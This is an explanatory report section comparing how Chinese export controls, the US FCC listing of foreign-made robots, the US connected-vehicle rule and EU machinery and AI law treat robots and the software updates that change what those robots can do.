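A robot's top speed and longest jump depend on its software as well as its motors. Suppose a four-legged Unitree robot can jump 50 centimetres when it leaves China, below the limit of 60. A university in Munich then retrains its motion controller, and it can jump 70. Unitree would have needed a licence to ship the robot in that state, but nothing has crossed a border since, so the company has nothing to declare.

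If the manufacturer sends the improvement from China as an update, the software controls may apply. The announcement doesn't distinguish updates from new software, so on a plain reading a new version of a robot operating system could need a licence. If the ministry insisted on a licence for every update, security fixes for customers abroad could be delayed. The ministry has said only that it will approve applications that comply with the rules.

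Under China's rules, the exporter of a controlled robot must apply for a licence and enter the control code on the customs declaration. If a robot comes close to the limits, the exporter must declare that it is not controlled and give its actual specifications. Customs officers can question the figures and hold the shipment until they are satisfied. Chinese officials will therefore learn about robots just below their limits, while American officials get no notice of an ordinary sale of the Jetson T5000, which is at 86 percent of the American limit.

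### The American bar on new foreign-made robots

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, before anyone can import or sell them. A 2019 law, the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act, requires the FCC to keep a "Covered List" of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Equipment on the list cannot receive a new authorisation. On 27 July 2026, a group of agencies convened by the White House determined that foreign-made mobile robots posed such a risk, and the FCC (2026) added them to the list the next day.

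The listing covers machines that move on the ground, operate at a distance from a person and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), counting any docking station. They must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The listing includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026), it leaves out fixed industrial arms, medical devices, connected vehicles and drones. The commission had already listed foreign-made drones in December 2025. According to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), the agencies cited a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of household robots, reportedly as many as 7,000. A chip rule could hardly address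 that risk, since a vacuum cleaner with a very slow processor can still have a camera inside a home.

The definition mentions AI model weights, but only as one kind of software a robot might run. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) points out that coverage depends entirely on where the hardware comes from. The listing covers a robot built in Germany that runs an American model, but not a robot built in Ohio from mostly American parts that runs a Chinese model.

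A robot is "foreign-produced" if it fails the test that the US government uses to favour American goods in its own purchases. To pass, a company must manufacture the robot in the United States, and American parts must make up more than 65 percent of the cost of all its parts, or 75 percent from 2029. For a robot with $20,000 of parts, foreign parts must cost less than $7,000, or $5,000 from 2029. The test counts the price of the robot's computer, regardless of its speed. A Jetson Thor computer made abroad, at the developer kit's price of $3,499, would use up half of the $7,000 limit and 70 percent of the $5,000 limit.

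Lawyers disagree about an exception to the parts test. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) treats the test as waived for products that are commercially available off the shelf. *准入式贸易管控* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats this as unsettled because the commission hasn't explained how a procurement exception would work in a security rule. The answer could matter more than the percentages, because if the exception applies, a company could build a popular robot in Texas almost entirely from Chinese parts, provided that its work there counts as manufacturing. Packaging and simple testing usually don't count.

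### Older models and their updates

Models authorised before 28 July 2026 are exempt, so companies can still import and sell them, but proving that a model qualifies can be difficult. According to Han Kun, the commission publishes the models it has certified, but manufacturers can declare some products compliant themselves, and those don't appear in the public database. The commission has proposed requiring these products to be registered too. Even then, the database would list models but not how many robots had been sold.

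The exemption nearly left older robots without security fixes, because a rule in force since December 2025 bars changes to listed equipment, including its software. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026), issued on the day of the listing, suspends that rule until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that reduce harm to consumers, including those that fix vulnerabilities or keep a robot working.

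It's less clear what happens when an update gives a robot a new ability. A model that lets household robots climb stairs, for example, neither fixes a vulnerability nor keeps an existing function working, so it may fall outside the waiver. But the commission might never hear of the update, even if its own rules forbid it. A manufacturer files nothing for a change that doesn't degrade the characteristics it reported for certification. Those characteristics concern radio performance, and learning to climb stairs doesn't change the signals a robot transmits.

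Replacing the embedded AI module is a hardware change, which the waiver doesn't cover. A Chinese robot maker that wanted to swap a Jetson for a domestic chip in an older model would therefore face another obstacle in the American market. However, Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that in early November the commission allowed hardware changes to an already authorised robot for the first time. The commission also blocked two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, under restrictions on components that took effect on 13 October. Whether those restrictions would keep a Huawei Ascend processor out of an American-built robot depends on whether the commission would refuse to authorise the same robot if Huawei applied.

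Foreign manufacturers can ask the Department of War for a "conditional approval" until 1 January 2028. They must disclose their owners, parts, suppliers and the origin of the onboard software, commit to a plan for manufacturing in the United States, and then submit quarterly reports. The first approvals, in September, went to the Swedish lawn-mower maker Husqvarna and the Indian company ANSCER Robotics, according to Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026). Both approvals cover several products and have no end date, provided the companies keep to their plans and the products pass updated vetting. Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026) lists five more by late October, four for American companies and one for a South Korean company. Morrison Foerster thinks a company that relies heavily on Chinese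 suppliers is very unlikely to be approved.

For everyone else, enforcement begins with the manufacturer certifying that its robot isn't on the list. Han Kun describes a drone case that shows the weakness of this. Odyssey Robot had told the commission that it developed and made its drone in California and that a Texas company assembled it. A security researcher accused it of lying, the Texas company denied any connection, and the test report showed that the testing had taken place in China. In July 2026 the commission began proceedings to revoke the authorisation. It had not spotted the problem itself, although some of the evidence was in the company's application.

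### Connected vehicles

The Commerce Department's rule on connected vehicles, completed in January 2025, depends on who supplied a component. It bans certain hardware and software from companies with a sufficient link to China or Russia, even if they make it elsewhere. The ban covers the systems that connect a vehicle to outside networks and the software for automated driving. It applies to software from model year 2027 and to connectivity hardware from model year 2030. The robot listing, by contrast, took effect immediately and covers production in every foreign country.

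The rule restricts driving software but not the computer that runs it, unless that computer also handles the vehicle's connection. This is almost the reverse of a chip control, since the rule could allow a Chinese-designed driving chip running American software but does not allow an NVIDIA Thor running Chinese software.

Vehicle manufacturers and hardware importers have to file declarations of compliance, so they need to know who wrote the software. The rule exempts software developed before 17 March 2026, unless a company linked to China or Russia maintains or changes the software after that date. An update from such a company can therefore make a new car unsellable, even if the car drives exactly as before. The effect on cars already on the road is less certain, because the ban applies to imports and sales.

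Neither of the two American rules currently covers large autonomous trucks. The vehicle rule covers vehicles only up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), and the robot listing excludes connected vehicles of any weight. Sidley notes that the Commerce Department intends to address commercial vehicles separately.

### European safety law

European safety law addresses the harm a machine can do to people nearby, whoever built it. The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive. A manufacturer that sells a robot in the EU must assess the robot's hazards, including those from its software and autonomous behaviour, and keep technical documentation for ten years. An outside body must check a system before sale if it performs a safety function and has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning.

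People will probably argue a lot about what that phrase covers. A robot that keeps learning in a customer's factory clearly has such behaviour. It's less obvious whether a model does if the developer trained it once and then froze it, which is how most robot foundation models reach a robot. The model's role also matters. If a large model controls where an arm moves but a simple separate circuit stops the arm when someone comes close, the circuit performs the safety function. The manufacturer may then avoid the outside check, and this design is arguably safer than relying on the model to stop the arm.

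The AI Act builds on this test. It treats AI in a regulated product as high-risk if the AI is a safety component, or is itself the product, and if the product needs an outside assessment. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for such high-risk AI from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amending law also tries to reduce the overlap with product rules, so robot makers may meet some of the duties as machinery requirements instead.

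The high-risk classification does not depend on training compute. A model trained with 10<sup>18</sup> operations could be high-risk if it determines when a robot arm must stop, while a far larger model that selects which shirt to fold might not be.

The Machinery Regulation requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities immediately if it finds after the sale that its robot poses a risk. The robot must keep for five years a record of safety software installed after the sale, and an autonomous robot must keep data on its safety decisions for one year. Officials can ask for these records but don't receive them routinely. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, typically the robot maker, has to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died. Providers and professional users also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

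European law comes closest to regulating updates according to what they let a robot do. Under the AI Act, a change is a "substantial modification" if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. An update that turned a high-risk cleaning robot into one that lifts patients would qualify. The Machinery Regulation similarly covers unplanned physical or digital changes that create a hazard or increase a risk enough to require new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change can take on the manufacturer's duties, so a warehouse that installs its own model should check whether this applies before it switches the robot on.

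Both laws give manufacturers a reason to describe future updates broadly in the first assessment, because a planned change is less likely to count. This makes sense for a company that has tested what it plans to release. But a robot foundation model can attempt new tasks from a written instruction, so it is hard to say in advance which of its abilities anyone has assessed.

Suppose five companies use the same model in 40,000 robots, and a new version fails to recognise glass doors. One robot crashes through a door in Lyon and injures someone. If the model is a high-risk system, the company that sold the robot has to report the accident, and the French authorities can demand the company's records. But the company may not know which others use the model, and neither law requires the model's developer to keep a count of the robots that run it. AI in machinery doesn't have to appear in the AI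 Act's public database, which is for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing. The developer could probably count the robots from its update server, if they connect to one.

### What each kind of rule can observe

| Rule | What triggers it | Who reports, and what authorities can learn | Does it catch an update that changes a robot's abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip limits | A chip's TPP and performance density | The exporter, for controlled chips: quantity, buyer and destination | No |
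| US end-user controls | Who receives an item, or its use | The exporter applying for a licence: item, buyer and stated use | Only if supplying the update itself needs a licence |
| Training-compute thresholds | Total FLOP used to train a model | The developer: the model's training, risks and serious incidents | Only if further training crosses a threshold, or a company modifies another's model heavily |
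| China's legged-robot controls | A robot's physical performance, or software and technology for legged robots | The exporter: shipments and specifications, including those of robots just below the limits | Possibly, if the update comes from China |
| US robot listing | Foreign production | The manufacturer: authorised models, plus parts, owners and factory plans if it seeks an exemption | It may forbid one, but often nobody has to report it |
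| US connected-vehicle rule | A supplier's links to China or Russia | The vehicle maker or importer: a declaration about hardware and software suppliers | Only because of who wrote it |
| EU machinery and AI rules | Risk to people, with stricter duties for AI in safety functions | The manufacturer: risks and serious incidents, with logs and software records on request | Yes, if the change was unplanned and affects safety or compliance, or alters a high-risk system's purpose |
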